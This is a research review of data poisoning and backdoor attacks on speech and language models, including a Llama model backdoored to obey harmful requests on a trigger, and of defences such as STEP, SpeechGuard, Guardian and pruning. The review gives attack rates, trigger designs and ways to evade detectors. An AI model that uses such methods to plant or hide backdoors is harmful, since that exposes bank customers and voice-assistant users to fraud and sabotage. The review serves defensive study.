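Most of the speech experiments used little data. VENOMAVE, the attack on single recordings, used a version of Speech Commands with about 29 hours of audio, and Whisper's training set is more than 20,000 times larger. On its smaller, spoken-digit dataset, VENOMAVE altered 25 seconds of audio, or 0.17% of the total. The same attack on Whisper's data would take 1,156 hours of altered speech if success depends on the share of data altered, but still 25 seconds if it depends on the amount.

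Souly and colleagues studied this question in text models. They trained language models of four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), and gave the larger models more text, as developers normally do. They added 100, 250 or 500 documents to each training set to teach the model to write gibberish after a certain phrase. The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size, although the largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training text and 0.00016% of the largest's.

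Fine-tuning followed the same pattern. The team trained Llama-3.1-8B to obey harmful requests that contained a trigger, and the number of poisoned examples needed changed little when the clean examples increased from 1,000 to 100,000.

These models are now old, and the result has two limitations even for text. Further training on clean data gradually weakened another of the team's backdoors, one that made a model switch from English to German. The team also didn't test whether backdoors from the first stage of training survive the later stages that turn a model into a finished assistant.

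For speech, the evidence is mixed. Koffas and colleagues' tone needed no more clips in their larger dataset than in their smaller one. This fits with Souly's result, but the larger dataset was less than three times the size of the smaller. MASTERKEY, however, depended heavily on the share of speakers with poisoned recordings. The difference may be because the two attacks teach a model different things. A command backdoor links one sound to one label, which a model can learn from a fixed number of examples. MASTERKEY has to place one voice close to everybody's, so the work grows with the number of speakers. These results therefore don't show that 250 clips are enough to poison every speech model.

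### Synthetic speech as cheap poison

With text-to-speech, an attacker who needs thousands of clips can generate them instead of recording them. *Backdoor Attacks on Speech Emotion Recognition via TTS-Generated Poisoning*, a study from June 2026, argues that this greatly lowers the barrier to poisoning, since text-to-speech can produce any words in any voice. The study covers systems that recognise emotions in speech, rather than commands or speakers' identities.

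Its experiments support a narrower claim. The team mixed a short piece of generated speech, the trigger, into real recordings from existing collections. The abstract refers to "low poisoning ratios", but the lowest rate tested was 10%, and the comparison across four languages used 60%. At 60%, the trigger made the models answer "angry" 96.3% of the time on an Arabic collection and 53.1% on a Mandarin one. On an English collection, the model that learned the backdoor quickest, out of four, needed a poisoning rate of about 40% before the attack worked more than 80% of the time. No outsider could replace 40% of a large company's data. But collections of emotional speech are often small, so a high rate may still mean only hundreds of clips.

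Krčo and colleagues provide better evidence that generated speech is useful for poisoning: their backdoor worked more often when they added cloned speech to an actor's real recordings. The Russian clips in Common Voice show that people already submit generated speech in bulk, even when they mean no harm. Developers can't simply reject all generated speech, because some of them use it on purpose. The Russian collection on Microsoft's site, for example, openly includes 1.7 million generated clips of addresses, read by four artificial voices.

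### Why a thief would probably clone a voice instead

Voice cloning is the obvious choice for an attacker targeting one victim's bank account, because the attacker can try the result the same day. Kamel and colleagues cite independent audits in which cloned speech got past banks' live systems. An attacker who uses poisoning has to wait until a developer trains a model on the bad data and a bank adopts it, and has no control over either.

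| | Cloning | Poisoning a shared verification model |
|---|---|---|
| What the attacker needs | A recording of each victim | Access to training data, or a model that developers will adopt |
| Known prices | About $0.73 to $645 a voice | None for speech; $60 a year for 0.01% of an image collection |
| Time until the first attempt | Minutes or hours | Probably months |
| People exposed | One for each clone | Possibly every customer |
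| Known crimes | Several large frauds | None in Kamel and colleagues' survey |

Poisoning makes more sense as the number of victims grows. Suppose a clone costs c dollars for each victim, including the work of finding a recording. A poisoning attempt costs F dollars and has a probability p of reaching the product. For N victims:

cost of cloning = N × c

average cost of one successful poisoning = F / p

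Cloning and poisoning cost the same when N = F / (p × c), where N is the number of victims, F is the cost of a poisoning attempt, p is its chance of success and c is the cost of cloning one voice. If a clone costs $100, bribing an employee costs $60,000 and one poisoning attempt in ten succeeds, poisoning is cheaper above 6,000 victims. These figures are invented and ignore the risk of arrest, which is probably higher when bribing an employee, but they illustrate why an ordinary fraudster has little reason to attempt poisoning. A better detector of cloned speech would raise c and make poisoning more attractive.

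Cloning also can't replace some kinds of poisoning. A cloned voice can give a false command, but it can't make an assistant mishear its owner or ignore a call for help. An attacker who wants to sabotage a product or change what one executive's software transcribes has to interfere with the system itself. Such attackers may be few, but they could include governments and disgruntled employees, who care less about cost.

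### From one fault to many products

If a supplier installs a poisoned model at twenty banks, an attacker who knows the trigger can try it at all twenty. A single supplier can serve most of an industry, as Nuance did in 2022.

The effects of a poisoned dataset spread less predictably because each developer trains a different model on it. Whether one such dataset could compromise many systems depends on whether the effects carry over between models and datasets, which Kamel and colleagues call "largely unexamined". Of 11 VENOMAVE attacks that worked on one type of recogniser, only four also worked on another. The emotion study's trigger worked to some degree on all four of its models, but at a very high poisoning rate of 60%.

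Datasets are also reused in other datasets. Carlini and colleagues noticed that people rarely downloaded the largest image collections in full, because smaller collections already contained the parts they wanted. Speech developers also combine sources. Borodin and colleagues trained their verification model on seven public collections, and Slator's *Google Flags Serious Data Quality Issues in Public Multilingual Speech Datasets* reports that Common Voice and two similar collections are essential for training and testing models such as Whisper. A developer may not know that a poisoned clip has arrived through a third party.

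An attacker could harm fewer people than a poisoned model exposes. If a service with 1.5 million enrolled customers, as many as HMRC had verified by mid-2025, used a model with a fault like MASTERKEY's, one clip would pass as more than a million of them, even at the lowest success rate in the main test (70.7%). At five minutes a call, a single caller would need about ten years to get through those million accounts. Software could place many calls at once, but the service could then notice the same voice being used for thousands of customers.

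One broadcast can reach many voice assistants at once. In 2017, a Burger King advert set off Google Home speakers in people's homes. If those speakers had shared a backdoor, a trigger in the soundtrack could have activated it in all of them within seconds. A backdoor that responds only to a particular journalist's voice would do far less damage, even if it were in millions of phones, because it could affect only one person.

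Bad data can also stay in use after someone discovers it. Carlini and colleagues point out that if someone vandalises a Wikipedia page just before a scheduled copy of the site, the copy keeps the false text even if an editor corrects the page minutes later. Common Voice publishes its data in numbered versions, so a clip that reviewers reject today remains in the versions people have already downloaded. According to the Mozilla Foundation, developers have needed an account to download the data since October 2025, so Mozilla could warn recent users about a bad clip. It would have no easy way to reach everyone who still trains on a copy downloaded before then.

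## How well can poisoned voice models be detected, repaired or contained?

A developer can search the recordings for poisoned samples before training and try to repair the model afterwards. A company that uses the model can check each request as it arrives and limit what a spoken request can trigger. The choice of defence depends on access to the training data and the model's inner workings. Amazon controls both for Alexa, while a bank that rents speaker verification from a supplier may see only whether the system accepted a caller.

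Most of the experiments below test a defence against attacks that other researchers had designed before it existed. Detection rates would probably be lower against an attacker who had read about the defence and adapted to it.

### Filtering the recordings

The simplest precaution is to keep records of where recordings came from. If a developer notes who supplied each recording and through which collection, then on finding one bad clip the developer can trace that person's other clips, remove them all and retrain. A checksum can confirm that a downloaded model is the one its developer released. Neither measure shows that the original recordings or model were harmless, and there is little to record about who supplied a clip if the collection does not require an account.

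Software can also look for recordings that don't fit their labels. *Clustering Unsupervised Representations as Defense against Poisoning Attacks* (Thebaud, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) tested this on Speech Commands, the collection of single spoken words. The paper went online in June 2026 but was probably written several years earlier, since the team knew of no published defence against poisoning for speech systems.

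Researchers added a quiet clap to about 5,400 of the 85,511 training clips, all recordings of words other than "left", and labelled them "left". These poisoned clips outnumbered the 3,577 genuine recordings of "left".

The filter starts by training a network on the sounds alone, because the labels may be false. The network turns each clip into a list of numbers, which the filter uses to sort the clips into 1,000 groups of similar ones. In each group, the filter keeps the clips with the most common label and discards the rest. A recording of "dog" with an added clap and the false label "left" should be grouped with other recordings of "dog", most of them labeled correctly, and so be discarded. The filter then uses the remaining clips to separate the words more sharply and repeats the sorting.

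The team compared this with two older filters designed for images, which look for unusual patterns inside a model trained on the poisoned data.

| Filter | Poisoned clips removed | Clean clips removed | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 99.75% |
| Activation clustering | 4.23% | 24.39% | 99.26% |
| Spectral signatures | 70.27% | 43.29% | 99.51% |
| Thebaud and colleagues | 99.72% | 5.50% | 0.25% |

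Removing 70% of the poisoned clips did not prevent the backdoor, because the remaining 1,600 or so were enough to train it into the model. The new filter left about 15 poisoned clips.

It also threw away about 4,400 clean clips. If many of those came from people with unusual accents or speech, the recogniser would work less well for them. Thebaud and colleagues tried to reduce the loss by removing clips only from the most suspicious label. In one test with fewer poisoned clips, this variant seems to have picked the wrong label, and the attack still worked 97.5% of the time.

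The filter depends on the attacker using false labels, so it would have no basis for discarding the poisoned clips in a clean-label attack. Thebaud and colleagues varied the trigger's sound, volume, length and position, but they did not design any of their attacks to evade the filter.

### Finding two people in one account

Another kind of check looks for customer accounts in which an attacker has replaced some of the enrolment recordings. Comparing the voiceprints within an account fails if the provider has already trained the model on that corrupted account, because the training makes the model produce similar voiceprints for the two voices. Li and colleagues plotted the voiceprints from 1,116 accounts and saw no difference between normal and corrupted ones.

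They therefore trained a second network, Guardian, to find subtler differences. It takes two voiceprints of 512 numbers each from the same account and interleaves them in a square grid, with alternating rows from each, to compare them piece by piece. It then estimates the probability that the account is corrupted. Guardian does this for ten random pairs and compares the ten results with those of accounts whose status is known. It gives the account the status shared by most of the 11 accounts with the most similar results.

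The number of pairs matters because half the recordings in a corrupted account belong to the customer, so a random pair of different recordings includes both the customer and the attacker only 56% of the time. Guardian detected 45.8% of corrupted accounts with one pair per account and 95.2% with ten.

In the main test, where 5% of accounts were corrupted, Guardian found 95.3% of the corrupted accounts and classified 95.0% of all accounts correctly. These figures imply that it also flagged about 5% of normal accounts. On a collection of speakers it had not trained on, it found 80% of the corrupted accounts.

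An attacker who knows about Guardian could insert cloned speech in the victim's voice instead of the attacker's own speech. When Li and colleagues tested this, Guardian found only 12.4% of the corrupted accounts. DeepSonar, a separate detector of generated speech, found 93.9% of the accounts with cloned speech but only 5% of those with an attacker's real voice, so a provider would need both detectors. The cloning tool dates from 2019, so DeepSonar might do worse on newer clones.

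Later work by another group was less favourable. In *Securing Voice Authentication Applications Against Targeted Data Poisoning* (2024), Mohammadi, Sood and colleagues rebuilt Guardian, trained it on data in which only 5% of accounts were corrupted, and compared it with their own version. In 2025 they published a broader framework that also searches for one kind of backdoor.

| Detector | Who tested it | Corrupted accounts found |
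|---|---|---|
| Guardian (2022) | Li and colleagues | 95% |
| Guardian, rebuilt | Mohammadi and colleagues, 2024 | 36% |
| 2024 detector | Mohammadi and colleagues, 2024 | 68–70% |
| 2025 framework | Mohammadi and colleagues, 2025 | 93–95% |

Much of Guardian's fall probably comes from how Li and colleagues trained it. They trained several voice models, each with different victims, and pooled the results so that Guardian's training data included plenty of corrupted accounts. Without this step, its detection rate dropped to 26.6%. A provider can create as many corrupted accounts as it wants for training, even if real attacks are rare, as Mohammadi and colleagues argue.

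The 2024 detector's main result is a 92% detection rate, measured before the software combined its separate results into one verdict per account. Mohammadi and colleagues report that it then flagged at most 1% of normal accounts. This is hard to reconcile with the 79% overall accuracy they give for the same test, in which 95% of accounts were supposed to be normal.

Detection also fell from 99% when 0.1% of the people in the collection were attackers (about two people) to 68% when 10% were. With only two attackers, the same voices probably appeared in both training and test accounts, so the detector may have learned to recognise those two people.

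The 2025 framework adds a first stage aimed at Cai's pitch attack. The software measures the energy at the frequencies where the hidden signal should appear, combines it with measures of pitch, and flags accounts with unusual scores. A network then sorts accounts into normal, corrupted and backdoored. Mohammadi and colleagues report that this cut the backdoor's success rate from at least 95% to between 4% and 15%, depending on the collection.

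False alarms were common. Of the accounts that the network called corrupted, 24% were not corrupted in tests on audiobook readings, and 32% were not in tests on celebrity interviews. The first stage also flagged or set aside for manual review about 9% of the interview accounts that had no trigger. Mohammadi and colleagues did not test the framework against an attacker who knew of it, and a different trigger might avoid the frequencies it checks.

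### Pruning and retraining the model

If a model has already been poisoned, the developer can try to remove the backdoor without retraining it from scratch. One method, pruning, is based on the idea that some of the network's units respond to the trigger but hardly at all to ordinary speech. The developer runs clean recordings through the model and deletes the units that are least active.

In *EmoBack*, Schoof, Conti and colleagues (2024) tested pruning against a backdoor triggered by emotion. They imagined police using speaker identification to monitor calls, and a suspect speaking in a sad voice so that the system names an innocent person. They planted the backdoor by putting the target's name on existing recordings of people speaking with a certain emotion. With 10% of the data poisoned, the attack succeeded up to 98.9% of the time. The main datasets had only ten speakers each, so identification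 was fairly easy.

Pruning only the last convolutional layer had little effect on some of the models, but light pruning across many layers worked better. With surprise as the trigger, it lowered the attack success rate by around 40% and left accuracy on clean inputs almost unchanged. On models where the attack had worked more than 80% of the time, roughly half of the attempts would still succeed.

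A backdoor triggered by a neutral tone of voice was harder to remove. Schoof and colleagues suggest that this is because neutral speech strongly activates the network in normal use, including the units the backdoor needs. Heavier pruning damaged the model's ability to recognise any speaker. An attacker who expects pruning could exploit this, and Mohammadi and colleagues note that some attacks already place the backdoor in units that ordinary inputs use.

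Schoof and colleagues also tried cleaning the sound before it reached the model, by rounding its values, smoothing it or lowering its sampling rate. These changes generally harmed ordinary recognition at least as much as they weakened the attack. When the trigger was a sad voice, coarse rounding reduced clean accuracy but the backdoor still worked.

Pruning is usually combined with further training on clean data, which the team skipped for lack of time. Further training alone removed Krčo and colleagues' speaker-activated backdoor from one Whisper model but only weakened it in a small audio language model. Mohammadi and colleagues report that the pitch attack still succeeded about 65% of the time after pruning and 45% after further training. A developer can't count on either method and, without knowing the trigger, can't directly check that the backdoor is gone.

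### STEP: an answer that is too stable or too fragile

A company that can't inspect a model's internals can still test how it responds to each recording. *STEP* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, March 2026) describes a detector that needs only the model's answers and a set of clean recordings. It checks for two unusual ways the model can respond to a recording that contains a trigger.

A company can look for signs of poisoning by mixing a second recording into a voice model's input and checking whether the output changes. Suppose a poisoned model is given "stop" with a faint tone in the background and outputs "off". If the company mixes in a recording of somebody saying "left", an ordinary model's output would often change, but the poisoned model may keep outputting "off" because the tone is still there.

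Other triggers break easily. If the trigger is the echo of a particular room, adding a different echo may destroy it and change the model's answer from "off" back to "stop". The model would usually still recognize an ordinary recording of "off" after such a small change, so the triggered answer changes more easily than it should.

STEP checks for both:

1. It records the model's answer to the original sound.
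2. It makes 11 mild changes, such as adding noise or echo, filtering out high frequencies or altering the speed, and notes which of them change the answer.
3. It mixes the sound with other people's speech at three strengths, five times each, and calculates how often the answer changes at each strength.
4. It compares both sets of results with those for clean recordings and gives each set a score for how unusual it is.
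5. It combines the scores and flags the recording if the total exceeds a threshold.

The combined score is a weighted average:

combined score = (1 − β) × score for mild changes + β × score for mixing

The weight β depends on how much each score varies among clean recordings, and the score that varies less counts for more. If the variance were 0.01 for mild changes and 0.03 for mixing, the mixing score would have a weight β of 0.25 and the mild-change score a weight of 0.75. A recording that scored 0.2 on mild changes and 0.9 on mixing would then have a combined score of 0.75 × 0.2 + 0.25 × 0.9 = 0.375.

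Wang and colleagues tested STEP on seven backdoors in a model that identifies 251 speakers. They compared it with STRIP, an older detector that uses only the mixing test and needs the model's probabilities as well as its answers. The table gives each detector's equal error rate.

| Trigger | STRIP | STEP |
|---|---|---|
| Steady tone | 0.77% | 0.51% |
| Raised pitch with a hidden signal | 14.51% | 8.47% |
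| Emotional tone of voice | 29.67% | 6.78% |
| Musical effect | 18.97% | 8.13% |
| Everyday sound | 0.12% | 0.31% |
| Room echo | 30.19% | 7.53% |
| Ultrasonic tone | 0.52% | 0.06% |
| Average | 13.54% | 4.54% |

Each test compensates for the other's weakness. Mixing alone had an error rate of 45.3% on emotional speech, barely better than guessing, while mild changes alone had an error rate of 17.5% on the steady tone.

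STEP also worked on speaker verification, with an error rate of 1.2% against the tones that Zhai and colleagues used to impersonate unknown customers. On spoken commands, the rate was 4.4% for one model but 10.6% and 11.7% for two others. The team also played triggered recordings through a loudspeaker to three phones. STEP detected every recording that had fooled the model, but there were only ten recordings for each combination of attack, task and phone.

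The attackers in the main tests poisoned 20% of the training data, far more than most attacks need. A backdoor planted with less poison might be weaker and behave more like ordinary speech. STEP also works only when the model gives a single answer, such as a name or a command, so it can't yet check a transcript. Wang and colleagues suggest checking transcripts by measuring how much the text changes.

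Wang and colleagues did not test STEP against an attacker who knows about it. They argue that evading it would be difficult, because a trigger robust enough to survive mild changes will tend to dominate when mixed with other speech. That seems plausible for added sounds but less convincing when the trigger is a person's natural voice. Mild changes shouldn't remove the voice, and mixing should weaken it about as much as it weakens any other voice. They call the question an open problem.

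### SpeechGuard: removing the trigger from the sound

Most detectors leave the company to decide what to do with a suspicious request. *SpeechGuard* (Xin and Lv, 2026) tries to clean the recording so that the user still gets an answer. Xin and Lv posted it in July 2026, but it comes from a 2024 conference, so its results are older than STEP's.

SpeechGuard's first stage is an improved version of STRIP. It mixes the request with other recordings and measures how uncertain the model becomes. The measure is entropy, which for one mixture is:

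entropy = −(p₁ × log₂ p₁ + p₂ × log₂ p₂ + …)

Each p is the probability the model gives to one of the commands. With four commands at 25% each, the entropy is 2. If one command has 97% and the others 1% each, it is about 0.24. If a request's average entropy stays low however the software mixes it with other speech, the request probably contains a trigger. Xin and Lv keep the added speech at the same strength relative to the request, because speech added at a fixed volume would drown out a quiet speaker and hardly affect a loud one.

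In the second stage, a network labels each cell of the spectrogram as speech or trigger, silences the trigger cells, and converts the rest back into audio for the model.

Xin and Lv tested two small networks on ten command words and on spoken digits, with 1% of the training data poisoned. The triggers were random noise, environmental noise such as a whistle, and a 6,000 Hz tone that they call ultrasonic, although people can hear it. When set to flag 1% of clean recordings, the detector missed between 0% and 16.1% of triggered ones. The highest miss rate was for environmental noise on command words, and it fell to 6.5% when the threshold allowed 5% false alarms.

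Cleaning brought the attack success rate down from at least 98% to between 0.4% and 9.4%, but it didn't always recover what the user had said. After cleaning, the model recognised about 95% of commands that had carried the tone but only 61% of those that had carried random noise, because noise covers the same frequencies as speech. A false alarm can therefore make recognition less accurate. One model's accuracy fell from 96.9% to 60.4% when the software cleaned ordinary commands as if they contained random noise.

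SpeechGuard needs more from the defender than STEP does. Its first stage uses the model's probabilities, which many commercial services don't reveal. To train the second stage, Xin and Lv used 100 triggered recordings that the detector had caught and matched them with clean recordings, typically of the same word. A company under attack would first have to collect triggered recordings and work out what the speakers had really said.

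They did not test the system against an attacker who knew of it, and they assumed that the trigger is the same in every recording. When the trigger is a sad or neutral voice, there are no separate cells to switch off. The first stage might not catch it either, since another version of STRIP failed to detect Schoof's emotional triggers. In that test, one kind of error remained high even when the other was allowed to rise to 25% or 50%.

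### When almost every alarm is false

These error rates look low because the tests contain many poisoned examples. In real use, poisoned examples might be extremely rare. If a voice service receives a million requests a day and ten contain a trigger, a detector that catches 95% of triggered requests and wrongly flags 5% of clean ones, which is close to STEP's average, would catch nine or ten triggered requests and wrongly flag about 50,000 clean ones each day.

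The detector would catch nine or ten of the triggered requests and flag about 50,000 clean ones. The share of alarms that are right is:

(r × d) / (r × d + (1 − r) × f)

Here r is the share of requests that are poisoned, d is the detection rate and f is the false alarm rate. With these numbers, the result is 0.019%, or about one real attack in every 5,300 alarms. If employees spent a minute listening to each flagged request, the company would pay for more than 800 hours of listening a day to find fewer than ten attacks.

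The false alarm rate would have to fall to about one in 100,000 for half of the alarms to be right. The 1,000 clean recordings that Xin and Lv used to set their threshold are too few to measure such a rate. A stricter threshold would also miss more attacks.

The company can do better by checking only requests that could cause serious harm, such as those that move money or open a door. If these make up one request in 100 and include all ten attacks, the same detector checks 10,000 requests a day and gives about 500 false alarms, and one alarm in 54 is correct. With that many false alarms, it is reasonable to ask flagged users for a PIN but not to lock them out.

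STEP may raise more false alarms for people whose speech is affected by a stroke or cerebral palsy. It learns what is normal from clean recordings, for which Wang and colleagues used audiobook readings and one-second commands. Recognisers often assign lower confidence to affected speech, so small changes to the sound could alter their output more often, and STEP could wrongly flag this as a fragile trigger. A company could reduce the problem by including recordings of these speakers in its clean set.

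### Limiting what a compromised model can do

A second factor, such as a code from the customer's phone, protects an account from a backdoor as well as from a cloned voice, so the bank doesn't have to know which kind of attack it faces. But if the voice model has a backdoor, the second factor is the only one left, so it has to be strong enough on its own. US federal agencies can't count voice as an authentication factor.

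The extra step is much harder for some people than others. O'Connor (2026) argues in *The customer authentication gap banks can't afford to ignore* that multifactor checks have inadvertently made it harder for many disabled customers to access their accounts. A blind customer may have to find a code and hear it read out before it expires, on the same phone they are using for the call. Someone who can't use their hands may have chosen voice verification because they can't type a code or press a button. Banks can offer several second factors and let customers choose, but each one costs money to run and gives attackers another route to try.

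Confirmation on another device guards against a transcript that contains an order nobody gave. The message has to state the action, for instance "Send $5,000 to this account?", because a customer who sees only "Confirm your request" may approve the wrong thing. The answer also has to bypass the suspect model, which could turn a spoken "no" into "yes".

For someone who depends on voice, a spoken PIN is a useful compromise. The agent reads the action aloud, and the customer approves it by saying the PIN. A backdoor that can add "yes" to a transcript can't add a PIN the attacker didn't know when planting the backdoor. Other people in the room may overhear the PIN, and customers with memory or speech difficulties may need another method.

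Limiting what voice alone may authorise is less disruptive because most requests stay as they are. A bank could let a caller with a recognised voice hear a balance but not add a new payee, and a household could let anyone turn on the lights but not unlock the door. The burden falls on people who use voice for nearly everything. Requiring an app for every payment is a small nuisance to most customers but may shut out someone who can't use the app, so the bank needs a staffed alternative.

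Limits don't help when the attack makes an assistant ignore or garble what its owner says. A person who uses voice to call for help needs another way to do so, such as a large button, an eye-controlled screen or an alarm that doesn't depend on the same speech model.

Finally, a provider needs to be able to withdraw a poisoned model. It can keep an earlier version ready, but that version is safe only if it wasn't trained on the same poisoned recordings. Records of where the recordings came from can help show whether it was. A speech-to-text model is fairly easy to replace because the new model also produces text.

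Speaker verification is harder to repair, since one model's voiceprints generally can't be compared with another's. If the provider has kept the enrolment recordings, it can run them through the new model, but a store of customers' voices is attractive to thieves. If it has kept only the voiceprints, every customer must enrol again. At one minute each, re-enrolling 1.5 million customers would take 25,000 hours of calls, and an impostor could enrol in the customer's place on any of them. Until re-enrolment is finished, the provider has to identify people in some other way, and could offer everyone the alternatives it maintains for disabled customers.
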